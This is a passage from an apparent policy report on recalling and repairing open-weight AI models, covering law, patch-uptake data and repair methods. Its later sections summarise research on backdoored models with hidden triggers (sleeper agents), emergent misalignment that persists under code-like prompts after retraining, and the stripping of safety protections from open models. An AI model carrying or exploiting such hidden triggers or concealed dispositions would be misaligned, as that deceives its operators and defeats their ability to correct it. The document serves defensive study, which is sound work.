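| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software | A failed update must leave the vehicle safe | A controlled process for updates | Vehicle manufacturer |
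| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Tested continuity and exit plans | Policies for patches and updates | Financial firm |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The developer considers the disruption a shutdown would cause | Full shutdown of copies the developer controls | Developer |

The AI Act has the broadest scope. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as scoring people's credit or triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's text of *Article 20* requires providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and to inform the deployers who use it. The Commission's text of *Article 3* defines recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so a system can be recalled without being returned.

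Deployers have their own duty, which is the closest to the one proposed here. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, they must suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article sets no time limit beyond "without undue delay", and it doesn't mention a drill or a replacement. A hospital that builds a system from downloaded weights and runs it under its own name would probably also count as the provider, so it would have to recall the system itself.

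Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, national authorities can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall and set a deadline of up to 15 working days. In the allergy example, the full three weeks would allow about 210 more omissions, so an authority would need to set a much shorter deadline.

The Act is weaker on continuity. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which may be achieved through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not require a backup of different origin, or one that can keep the service running during a recall.

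Most of these duties also won't apply for some time. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed Articles 15, 20 and 26 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but authorities will have few high-risk requirements to enforce until the postponed articles take effect. The imaginary network's letters and summaries may not count as high-risk.

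*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as gpt-oss-120b, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The AI Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do about weights that other people have already copied. The 2026 amendment offers a hint in its ban on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under that ban, the fixes a provider must make after release have to be reasonable for the way it distributed the system, and the text gives open-source releases as an example.

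The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices, mostly from December 2027. Its annex (cyberresilienceact.eu) requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where appropriate, these updates install automatically by default, but users can postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years unless people will use it for less time (Springlex, 2024). The law deals with security weaknesses, so it might not cover an AI model that omits allergies, and it isn't clear that a file of weights alone counts as a product.

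Regulation 156 most clearly combines resilience and correctability. A carmaker must be able to identify the vehicles that need an update and check that the update is compatible with them. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This is easier for a carmaker than for an AI developer, because the carmaker has a record of every vehicle it built and owners rarely rewrite the software.

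DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, has the strictest continuity requirements. Firms must keep an inventory of their information systems, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and plan how to leave a technology supplier without disrupting important services. They must also design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to contain an incident. The exit plans are meant for firms that have a contract with a supplier, but a bank that downloads a free model may have no supplier to leave, just as Airbnb and DoorDash had no agreement with the developers of the models they used.

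SB 1047 would have barred developers from training very expensive models until they could carry out a "full shutdown." The final text limited the shutdown to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This made the requirement possible to meet but excluded every downloaded copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

None of these laws requires an operator to show that it can stop an AI model while keeping the service running. A European bank that scores credit with AI will come close to facing that requirement once the high-risk rules apply, because the AI Act will require it to suspend a dangerous system and DORA already requires a tested continuity plan. A hospital has no equivalent of DORA's rules for its AI, although a health ministry could write similar rules into its contracts. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that public buyers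 ask for exit options from proprietary systems, and buyers could ask for the same options with open-weight systems.

### The cost to small operators

A large hospital group can afford a second fallback and a drill, but a village clinic with one technician may not be able to, and might give up its local model instead. The clinic would then depend entirely on a hosted service, which would defeat the duty's purpose. The EU's experience supports this worry, since lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than they expected.

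Supporters reply that operators have less work to do when they run fewer copies and depend on them less. A clinic with one copy needs only a one-line inventory, can stop the model with a power switch, and can have a doctor write the letters as its second fallback. A drill might take an hour a year. Regulators could also exempt any operator that can do without its model for a week.

This is less convincing for a medium-sized operator that has built a model deep into its work. An organisation in the position DoorDash described could need months of engineering to prepare a real alternative. But the same organisation would have the most trouble if a flaw appeared without warning, so that work is more a reason to give it time to comply than to exempt it.

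### A de facto ban on open release

Developers of open-weight models fear that any recall requirement would end open release. They would be right if the requirement covered published weights, which nobody can recall. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text (2026) shows. Article 93 could still create a problem if the Commission requested a recall that the developer couldn't carry out.

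Placing the duty on operators leaves developers free to publish models, but it could reduce demand for them, since a cautious hospital might decide that a hosted model involves less paperwork. Regulators can limit this effect by applying the same test to hosted models. A hospital that relies on one also needs a named authority, a time limit and a fallback of different origin, and it can fail the test if its only backup is another service built on the same model. When both face the same test, self-hosting has an advantage because the hospital can rehearse a stop whenever it likes.

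### Speech and export law after publication

In the United States, rules about published weights also raise First Amendment questions. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights to exchange ideas, so courts might treat them differently. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. A law requiring permission before publication would be at the greatest risk of being struck down, because American courts are especially suspicious of restraints on speech before it occurs.

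Export law has a similar gap. US export rules generally don't cover technology and software that are already public. The Commerce Department could demand a licence for Claude Fable 5 in June because Anthropic had not published the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Extending controls to the published weights would restrict people who send the file abroad but would not affect copies already there.

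A duty on operators avoids most of the speech objection. A hospital required to be able to switch off its summarising software can still keep, study and publish the model file. The law would regulate how the hospital runs a medical service, as it already does in many other ways. The objection returns if lawmakers define critical services too broadly. A newspaper that drafts articles with a local model could reasonably object to a rule that required it to stop on a regulator's order.

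### Recall powers used for politics

Opponents of recall can point to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, and the House inquiry raises a similar concern. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in saying so, but officials who want to discourage the use of Chinese models by naming the companies that use them are pursuing more than safety.

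Supporters reply that a law can require a hospital to be able to stop its copies within 75 minutes without giving anyone else the power to order a stop. The hospital can keep the only switch. If a ministry does get that power, the law can require it to name the flaw, publish its evidence where that is safe, let the order expire after a few weeks and give the hospital a quick appeal. Article 79 includes some safeguards of this kind. An authority that imposes its own restrictions has to report its reasons and the operator's arguments to the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object.

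The second fallback also limits the damage from a bad order. If a government bans one model for political reasons, a hospital that can switch to another within two hours suffers much less harm.

This reply doesn't remove the danger, because a rehearsed stop makes an unjustified order easier to carry out, and a hostile government could use an inventory to find exactly whom to send it to. Hospitals already accept comparable risks with medicines, which regulators can pull from pharmacies at short notice. The balance of risks is different for an opposition party or a news organisation, and a recall duty should probably exempt them.

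## Whether operators install corrections

The effectiveness of a voluntary update channel depends on how many operators install the fixes. If nearly all of them install a fix within a few weeks, a health ministry has little left to enforce. If a large minority never do, someone has to tolerate the uncorrected copies or find a stronger way to reach them.

No one seems to have directly measured whether operators install corrections to model weights. The closest evidence comes from models that developers withdrew, scans of self-hosted servers, and decades of experience with software patches and product recalls.

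### Withdrawn weights that stayed in circulation

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and took it down within hours. The team said on Hugging Face that it had forgotten to do the required toxicity testing and promised to re-release the model soon. By then, several people had downloaded the files and reposted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for one of those copies, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

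The withdrawal seems to have made the model more popular for a while. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, a blog post by OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, described users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic. OctoAI kept offering it and had a testing firm run its own toxicity test. WizardLM-2 passed 98% of the test, compared with 89% for the Mistral model it was built on. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish that result. Still, Microsoft had announced only that it had missed a test, not that it had found a fault, so operators had little reason to delete anything. The case shows that copies can stay in use after a withdrawal, but it's weak evidence of how operators would react to a proven flaw.

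In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material in a data set used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, the company that had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model was downloaded over 6 million times in the month before its removal, and that it was still available on another platform, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives.

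A volunteer soon set up a mirror on Hugging Face, and its files have not changed since 7 September 2024. Hugging Face listed 3.77 million downloads for the mirror in April 2025, on its *SD v1.5* page, and 2.36 million that November. If these are monthly counts, as is usual on the platform, this one mirror was still getting about 40% of the original's traffic more than a year after the removal. Newer image generators may explain much of the decline. The counts overstate the number of users, since many programs download a model again whenever they start on a fresh machine.

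Some of the users who don't install a correction are the ones whose models most need it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. People who make such images will ignore a voluntary correction.

Microsoft withdrew another model in September 2025, this time citing misuse. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company released a speech generator on 25 August and removed the code on 5 September, after finding that people were using it in unintended ways. Others had already made copies. PyPI (2025), a library of Python software, carries a backup whose maintainer had saved both the code and the models. In 2026 Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* page still offered the largest model, from a copy that somebody had uploaded on 4 September, the day before the removal.

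These are only three cases, and removals of any kind are rare. *Towards Semantic Versioning*, a 2024 study of Hugging Face releases, found that only 95 of 52,227 model repositories became inaccessible during the study, some perhaps because their owners had renamed them. No developer in the three cases offered repaired weights when it removed the old ones, so although the cases show a good deal about withdrawing weights, they provide very little evidence of whether operators would accept a replacement.

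### What scans of self-hosted servers found

Ollama, a program for running models locally, by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Many people open it to the internet, often without a password, and anyone can then check its version number. Researchers can use these version numbers to track how operators maintain their servers, though the numbers identify the Ollama software, not the model's weights.

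Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet daily for a year, up to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses with an open Ollama server, 16,059 of them on the last day. They chose five security flaws that newer versions had fixed and tracked each address still running an older version. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded by the end of the scans, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. The rest, between a third and 70%, were still online with the flaw. Among the addresses that stayed online, fewer than one in ten had upgraded.

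The most common version over the whole year was 0.1.33, released in 2024. The next release fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server, but the share of servers without that fix rose from 7.9% to 9.3% during the year. For each of the five flaws, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after tracking began, already running a version older than the fix. Presumably some people were still following old installation guides or starting servers from old saved images.

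For some flaws the totals look much better. The share of servers open to one kind of credential theft fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, but hardly any operators had patched. Old servers had gone offline and new ones had arrived with newer software. Attributing the whole drop to patching would wrongly suggest that half the operators patched in a little under six months. A developer could easily make the same mistake if it judged a recall's success by the share of downloads or active copies on the new version.

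The 2.90% is best treated as a pessimistic case in which nobody is responsible for maintenance, rather than as a forecast for hospitals. The scans follow internet addresses, so they count operators as having disappeared if they rebuilt a server at a new address with the latest version or put it behind a firewall. Some of the disappearances were therefore probably corrections. The scans also miss well-protected servers, and people who leave a model open to the whole internet are probably less careful than a hospital's technicians.

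An earlier survey gives a better idea of who would need a warning. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 48% advertised that their models could call tools, so a faulty copy might be able to run code or use other systems. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, which makes their owners hard to contact. But 13% of the hosts produced nearly 76% of all sightings, so a campaign that reached them would cover most of the servers that are reliably online.

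Old models also stay in use inside other products. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use downloaded models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, or about 14%. They changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. Most of the model changes were additions, and developers sometimes added a second model to check the first and kept both. The study counts changes made for any reason, so it doesn't show how developers respond to a known fault, but it does suggest that they are less used to replacing models than libraries. A project with several models also has more of them to check when a warning arrives.

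### Patches and recalls outside AI

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, let attackers read the memory of servers that used a popular encryption library. Conditions for patching were close to ideal because the flaw made news worldwide, the fix was small and professional administrators ran the servers. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and estimated that 24% to 55% of those with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after the disclosure. So roughly 5% to 13% of the affected sites had not installed the fix.

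The Log4j flaw of December 2021 was harder to fix because the faulty component was buried inside thousands of other products, as an open-weight model can be. Scans of customers' systems by the security company Tenable showed that the share of systems that were vulnerable fell from 10% to 2.5% by October 2022, but 72% of organisations still had at least one. Tenable also found that 29% of the vulnerable systems had been clean at some point before the flaw returned. The same could happen in the hospital network if a technician restored one of its 40 servers from an old backup.

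Recalls of physical products do worse. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had brought in an average of about 65% of recalled passenger vehicles for repair. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gave a similar overall rate for household products in 2017. Companies dealt with most of the stock in warehouses and shops, but only about 6% of the products already in people's homes were returned or repaired. Similarly, taking a model off Hugging Face is easier than correcting the copies people have already downloaded.

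Four features might raise these rates, though the evidence for them is uneven.

- **Registered owners.** The commission found that about half of consumers responded when a company could contact them directly, compared with 6% overall. A car's registration serves the same purpose, at least until the records fall out of date.
- **Automatic installation.** Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million computers for *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). Programs that updated themselves had significantly shorter patching times.
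- **Notice, and repeated notice.** The Heartbleed researchers warned a random half of the operators who were still vulnerable. Within about a week, 39.5% of those operators had patched, against 26.8% of the others. Repetition is less promising. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues found that most recipients did nothing, and that sending the warning again did not lead to more patching.
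- **Penalties.** In Germany, the authorities can take a car off the road if its owner ignores a serious safety recall. That plainly gives owners a reason to comply, but countries differ in so many other ways that it's hard to say how much of any difference in completion comes from the penalty.

Open-weight models mostly lack all four. Hosting companies could partly make up for the missing register, because they know who rents their machines. Xu and colleagues traced 47% of their sightings to ten providers, which could detect an open server and write to the customer. This wouldn't help with machines that operators own, the kind a hospital is most likely to use for a fallback.

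### How many copies remain uncorrected

A simple formula separates two things that a completion rate mixes together. Let f be the share of copies whose operators will never install the correction. Let h be the half-life of the rest, meaning the time it takes for half of them to be corrected. After t days, the uncorrected share is:

f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose there are 100,000 faulty copies, 20% of them never update (f), and the number of faulty copies among the rest halves every 30 days (h). The 20,000 copies that never update stay faulty. Among the other 80,000, the number still faulty falls to 40,000 after 30 days, 20,000 after 60 and 10,000 after 90, so 30,000 copies in total are faulty after 90 days. After a year the total is almost exactly 20,000, and waiting longer barely reduces it.

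The next table shows what happens if the developer halves either h or f. A copy-day is one faulty copy running for one day.

| Assumption | Faulty copies after 90 days | Faulty copies after a year | Faulty copy-days in the first 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 20%, h = 30 days | 30,000 | 20,000 | 4.8 million |
| Half-life cut to 15 days | 21,250 | 20,000 | 3.5 million |
| Share that never updates cut to 10% | 21,250 | 10,000 | 4.3 million |

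Both improvements leave 21,250 faulty copies on day 90, but they help with different flaws. An ordinary fault, such as a missing allergy, does harm roughly in proportion to how long faulty copies are in use. Halving h prevents 27% of the faulty copy-days in the first three months, while halving f prevents 11%. Halving f would prevent as much harm after about seven months if every copy did the same amount of work, but the copies that never update probably include many forgotten servers that summarise nothing. For an ordinary fault, a developer should mainly try to speed up installation.

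The answer is different when a single faulty copy can cause a disaster. Suppose each faulty copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing one, independently of the others. With 20,000 faulty copies left, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 18%. Halving h doesn't change that figure after the first few months. Cutting f to 1% would leave 1,000 faulty copies and reduce the chance to about 1%. This calculation doesn't cover a flaw that attackers want to keep.

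The Log4j figures show the same difference. Although 97.5% of systems were free of the vulnerability, most organisations still had at least one vulnerable system that an attacker could have used to get in.

A voluntary channel could therefore work well for ordinary faults in copies run by competent operators who want the fix. It could also reduce the risk from a misaligned disposition, but relying on it would require a very small f, and nothing in the record suggests that voluntary notices achieve this. Even after Heartbleed, f was at least 5% over the first two months. With f at 20%, the channel could never correct more than 80% of copies. In the earlier comparison, even if 80% of copies were stopped at once, hosting was still the better choice when a serious flaw was more than 20% likely.

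### How far these figures apply to models

Installing new weights is usually more work than installing a patch. A security patch changes a few lines of code and is meant to leave everything else alone, whereas new weights can change any answer the model gives. After repeating its local training, the hospital may find that the repaired model writes worse letters. A longer half-life is therefore likely, and the House committee chairs' estimate that replacing derivatives can take months supports this. Some operators also have a reason to refuse new weights that they didn't have with the Heartbleed patch.

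In other ways, models are easier to correct than vehicles or household products. Operators don't have to take a model anywhere for repair, and those who can't install a correction can still switch the copy off. Models also improve quickly, so many operators will move to a newer one for other reasons, which removes the fault if the newer model doesn't share it. The vehicle and household figures probably understate how often professional operators who know about a fault would deal with it. As with household products, though, the maker of a model usually doesn't know who its small operators are.

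The imaginary hospital network is in a better position than most of the people in these studies, because it has technicians, a ministry that can give orders, and patients who suffer if it does nothing. Its f might be close to zero once the warning arrives, but it never registered with the developer, so the warning might not arrive. Since f includes operators who never hear of a flaw as well as those who ignore it, an inventory and a reliable way to receive notices are more useful than further reminders to people who already know.

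The number of running copies is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a case in which a developer released repaired weights for a specific fault and then measured how many operators installed them. No developer has had to warn operators about a disposition that their own copies had never shown, so there is no way to tell how they would respond.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with little extra work. When an Ollama server lists its models, it includes a hash of each one, so researchers could use the same daily scans to record when an operator replaces a model's weights, as well as when the operator upgrades the server software. The next time a developer fixes a minor fault in a popular model, researchers could send a notice to a random half of the visible operators and compare the two groups, as the Heartbleed team did. They would still learn little about hospitals behind firewalls,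 which would have to report their own figures.

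## Whether a flaw can be repaired in copies already made and modified

An update channel would be useless without a repair to send, even if every operator installed every update. Nobody can read a fault directly from the weights, so developers change the model's behaviour indirectly and then test whether the fault is gone. Their chance of success depends on the method and, even more, on whether anyone can trigger the fault on demand.

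### Five ways to repair a model

The most familiar method is further training, in which the developer collects examples of correct behaviour, such as long records paired with summaries that list every allergy, and trains the model to imitate them. This can change any of the weights, including ones unrelated to the fault. An adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, doesn't change the original weights, so an operator can remove it if it causes trouble. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes another small patch, a short block of trained numbers that the customer's software puts in front of every request.

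Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared repairing models with a brief round of safety training and with an adapter. They first damaged two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, by training them on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples, which left the models giving safe answers to only 2% to 18% of a set of harmful questions. Safety training brought that back to 100% in the best case, but in the worst case it stayed at 2%. The adapter restored it to 100% in all six cases. The researchers made the adapter by damaging a copy of the original model in small steps and training the adapter to restore safe answers at each step. On models retrained for harmless tasks, such as summarising dialogues, the adapter changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

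The result is impressive but narrow, because the experiment was designed for companies that retrain and host models for customers, and its main tests did not count refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Direct editing changes chosen weights by calculation. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running list of numbers that represents the text so far. Researchers run the model with and without the unwanted behaviour and take the average difference between the two lists, which gives a direction, b. They then alter the layer's output weights, W, so that the layer can no longer write anything along b:

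W(new) = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) used this edit against hidden triggers, with u as the part of b that does not overlap with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Without that precaution, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points in one test. The precaution and a further correction together reduced the rise to about 6 points.

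They made six poisoned versions of each of two models with about 4 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, the model insulted the user, refused an ordinary request or put a secret key into code. The table gives averages for one of the two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT.

| Repair | Triggered requests that still set off the behaviour | Change in ability | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | – |
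| Further training on ordinary examples | 69% | +0.8% | +1.4 points |
| Further training on ordinary examples with the trigger inserted | 29% | +0.7% | +6.0 points |
| Further training that keeps neighbouring layers consistent | 5% | −14.8% | +19.8 points |
| Direct edit | 1.7% | −0.5% | +4.0 points |

On the other model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the trigger still worked 5% of the time after the edit. The edit did worst against triggers that cause a refusal, which makes sense because it is designed to preserve refusals.

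Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon, while leaving the rest intact, but it has a poor record. Casper and colleagues report that papers often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while independent testers find that even the best methods fail after several hundred. Methods that withstand more retraining tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Teaching the model false beliefs about a dangerous procedure can also alter related beliefs.

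The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that leaving harmful material out of the original training data was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile retraining than defences added later. This method can't help a copy already in use, though it might produce a better replacement. Casper and colleagues note that even a model that had never learned about biological threats could answer questions about them when somebody supplied a relevant text.

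*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, found ways to remove the protections of all 21 leading open-weight models tested, so a repair lasts only in copies whose operators want it.

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by adding an external filter, without changing the model. The filter also blocked some harmless requests. The UK AI Security Institute considers filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, even though operators can switch them off.

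### Ordinary faults

A filter suits the imaginary hospital network's allergy fault because the patient's record already lists the allergies. If the model omits ten allergies a day, as assumed earlier, a filter that checks summaries against that list and catches 95% of omissions would miss one every two days. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 2,000 daily summaries, clinicians would have to check about 20 false alarms a day. That is tolerable for a few weeks while the developer retrains the model.

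The developer can then measure whether the retraining worked, because it can trigger the fault on demand. If the retrained model omits nothing in 6,000 records that were not used in the training, the developer can be 95% confident that the omission rate has fallen at least tenfold, to below 0.05%. The developer should also repeat the older tests, since retraining may have damaged something else. Most of the experiments above measured refusals of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence of how often retraining fixes an omission.

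### Hidden triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the usual safety training. This suggests that a little more training may not clean a poisoned model, and the 69% in the table above is consistent with this.

Later work has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from a model. When the trigger produced a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the trigger produced insecure code, which varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. Recovering the trigger makes Kim and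 colleagues' edit possible, since their method can only be used when the trigger is already known.

A clean scan makes it less likely that a model is poisoned but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody poisoned its model. If the scanner misses 12% of poisoned models, as it did in the first test, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. However, the largest model in those tests had 14 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than eight times as many, so the detection rate may not be the same for it.

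Other researchers have tried to remove triggers without finding them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a second trigger known to the defender, then training the model to ignore it. Different triggers for the same task can cause similar changes inside a model, so removing the known one may weaken the unknown one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this procedure in 115 experiments on models that act as agents. Planting the known trigger erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When the researchers planted up to four triggers together, removing one of them also removed a total of 52 of the 60 others.

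The researchers could check these repairs because they had planted the original triggers. A developer that only suspects a trigger can't run the same check, because a repaired model that behaves well may have lost the trigger or may not yet have been given the right phrase.

Operators might get some protection without repairing the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In controlled experiments, probes almost perfectly distinguished models about to misbehave from models behaving normally, even when the researchers had not used the trigger to build them. A hospital that holds the weights could run such a probe and block any answer it flags, but it would first need evidence that the probe works on the hospital's retrained model.

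### Misaligned dispositions

Researchers can create something close to a misaligned disposition and then try to repair it. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code starts to behave badly outside coding too.

Misalignment appears easy to reverse by retraining. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers retrained misaligned models to imitate a well-behaved one, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to near zero, even when the training examples were the unsafe ones that had caused the problem.

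In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the standard test, which asks questions such as how to make a quick buck, the retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a template that looked like computer code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often as on the standard test, though still only 0.41% of the time.

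The gap was much wider when the training data mixed bad examples with good ones from the start. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22% of the time with the code template. A developer who saw only the first figure would probably have released the model. The result shows how badly a standard test can mislead, although the experiment did not try to repair a finished model.

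One explanation is that the model learns when to behave well, as well as how. Training on good examples corrects its behaviour in similar situations, but the old behaviour survives in situations that resemble the bad examples. If the tests resemble the good examples, a repair can pass them without removing the old behaviour. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. The standard test has eight questions, which the researchers asked 100 times each. If a model gave 800 good answers, they could be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than about 0.4% of the time on those questions, but they would have learned very little about how it behaves with the code template.

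Retraining can also appear to succeed for a trivial reason. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. After matching the lengths, the researchers could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. Repairs therefore look less permanent, and an operator's local training could conceivably undo them.

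These experiments probably understate the difficulty in one respect, because the researchers caused the misalignment themselves and so knew which prompts might bring it back. A developer that discovers a disposition a year after release may not know where it came from, and so may not know which prompts to test. Checking is even harder if the model can recognise a test.

### When to replace the model instead

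Whether to patch a model or replace it depends on how much harm a failed patch would do, as well as on the quality of the patch. Suppose a patch takes an operator 2 units of work, and switching to a different model without the flaw takes 20. If a disposition that survived the patch would do harm equivalent to 1,000 units of work, replacement is better whenever the patch has more than a 1.8% chance of failing. If the harm would be only 50 units, the threshold is 36%. A developer could plausibly show that an allergy patch meets the looser threshold, but no current test could show that a repair for a misaligned disposition has less than a 1.8% chance of failing.

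A developer should lean toward replacement before attempting such a calculation if the behaviour returns when prompts resemble the data that caused it, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, or if a little ordinary retraining revives it. If outside testers who haven't seen the repair examples can still bring out the behaviour, that is also strong evidence against the patch. An unexplained cause is too, because without knowing the cause the developer can't design the most informative test.

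As with a rollback, the replacement must itself be free of the flaw, and a newer release by the same developer may not be.

### Fitting a repair to a modified copy

The developer's repaired weights don't include the hospital's local training. The simplest way to combine the two without repeating that training is arithmetic on the weights:

repaired local model = local model + (repaired original − faulty original)

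The same sum also equals the repaired original plus the hospital's own changes. This approach works if the repair and the local training act more or less independently. If both altered the same behaviour, they may cancel each other out or produce behaviour that neither party intended.

Weight changes from training one model can work well when added to a closely related model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, trained Llama 3.0 on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score as the retrained Llama 3.0. The method also helped with Malagasy but not with Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already better than the retrained Llama 3.0.

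Moving changes between models fails when the models are only distantly related. The same researchers moved changes between versions of the model OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. Changes from a version close to the final one raised the final version's score on school maths problems from 65.5% to 77.1%, but changes from a very early version cut it to 19.6%. A repaired model would usually be closely related to the faulty one, so the method is more likely to work for the hospital. However, these experiments measured ability, not whether a safety repair survived the addition of changes.

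Safety repairs are less dependable. Li and colleagues tested RESTA, an older method that adds a weight difference to restore safe behaviour. As they increased its strength, the share of safe answers from one damaged model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the accuracy of another customer's harmless model fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. Their own adapter avoided this trade-off, probably because they trained it on many levels of damage while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

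Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran a more realistic test on models that other people had already modified and published. They calculated one small patch for each original model and added it to the modified versions without further training. Across eight modified versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average safety score was about 5 points below the original's, and the patch raised it by 8.5 points. The patch also recovered about 55% of the loss in the overall score, which also covers cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability, but three of the eight models became worse overall. On modified versions of a much larger Qwen model, a similar patch raised the rate of refusing harmless requests by 7.6 points.

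The exact figures are uncertain because the three AI judges that scored the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. Still, the results varied widely between derivatives, so each operator has reason to test a patch before using it.

A patch can worsen the flaw it is meant to repair. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. A direct edit derived from the medical copy made that copy less misaligned, but one derived from the insecure-code copy made the medical copy significantly more misaligned. Modified copies of the same model may therefore need different repairs even if their symptoms look alike.

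### Tracing affected derivatives

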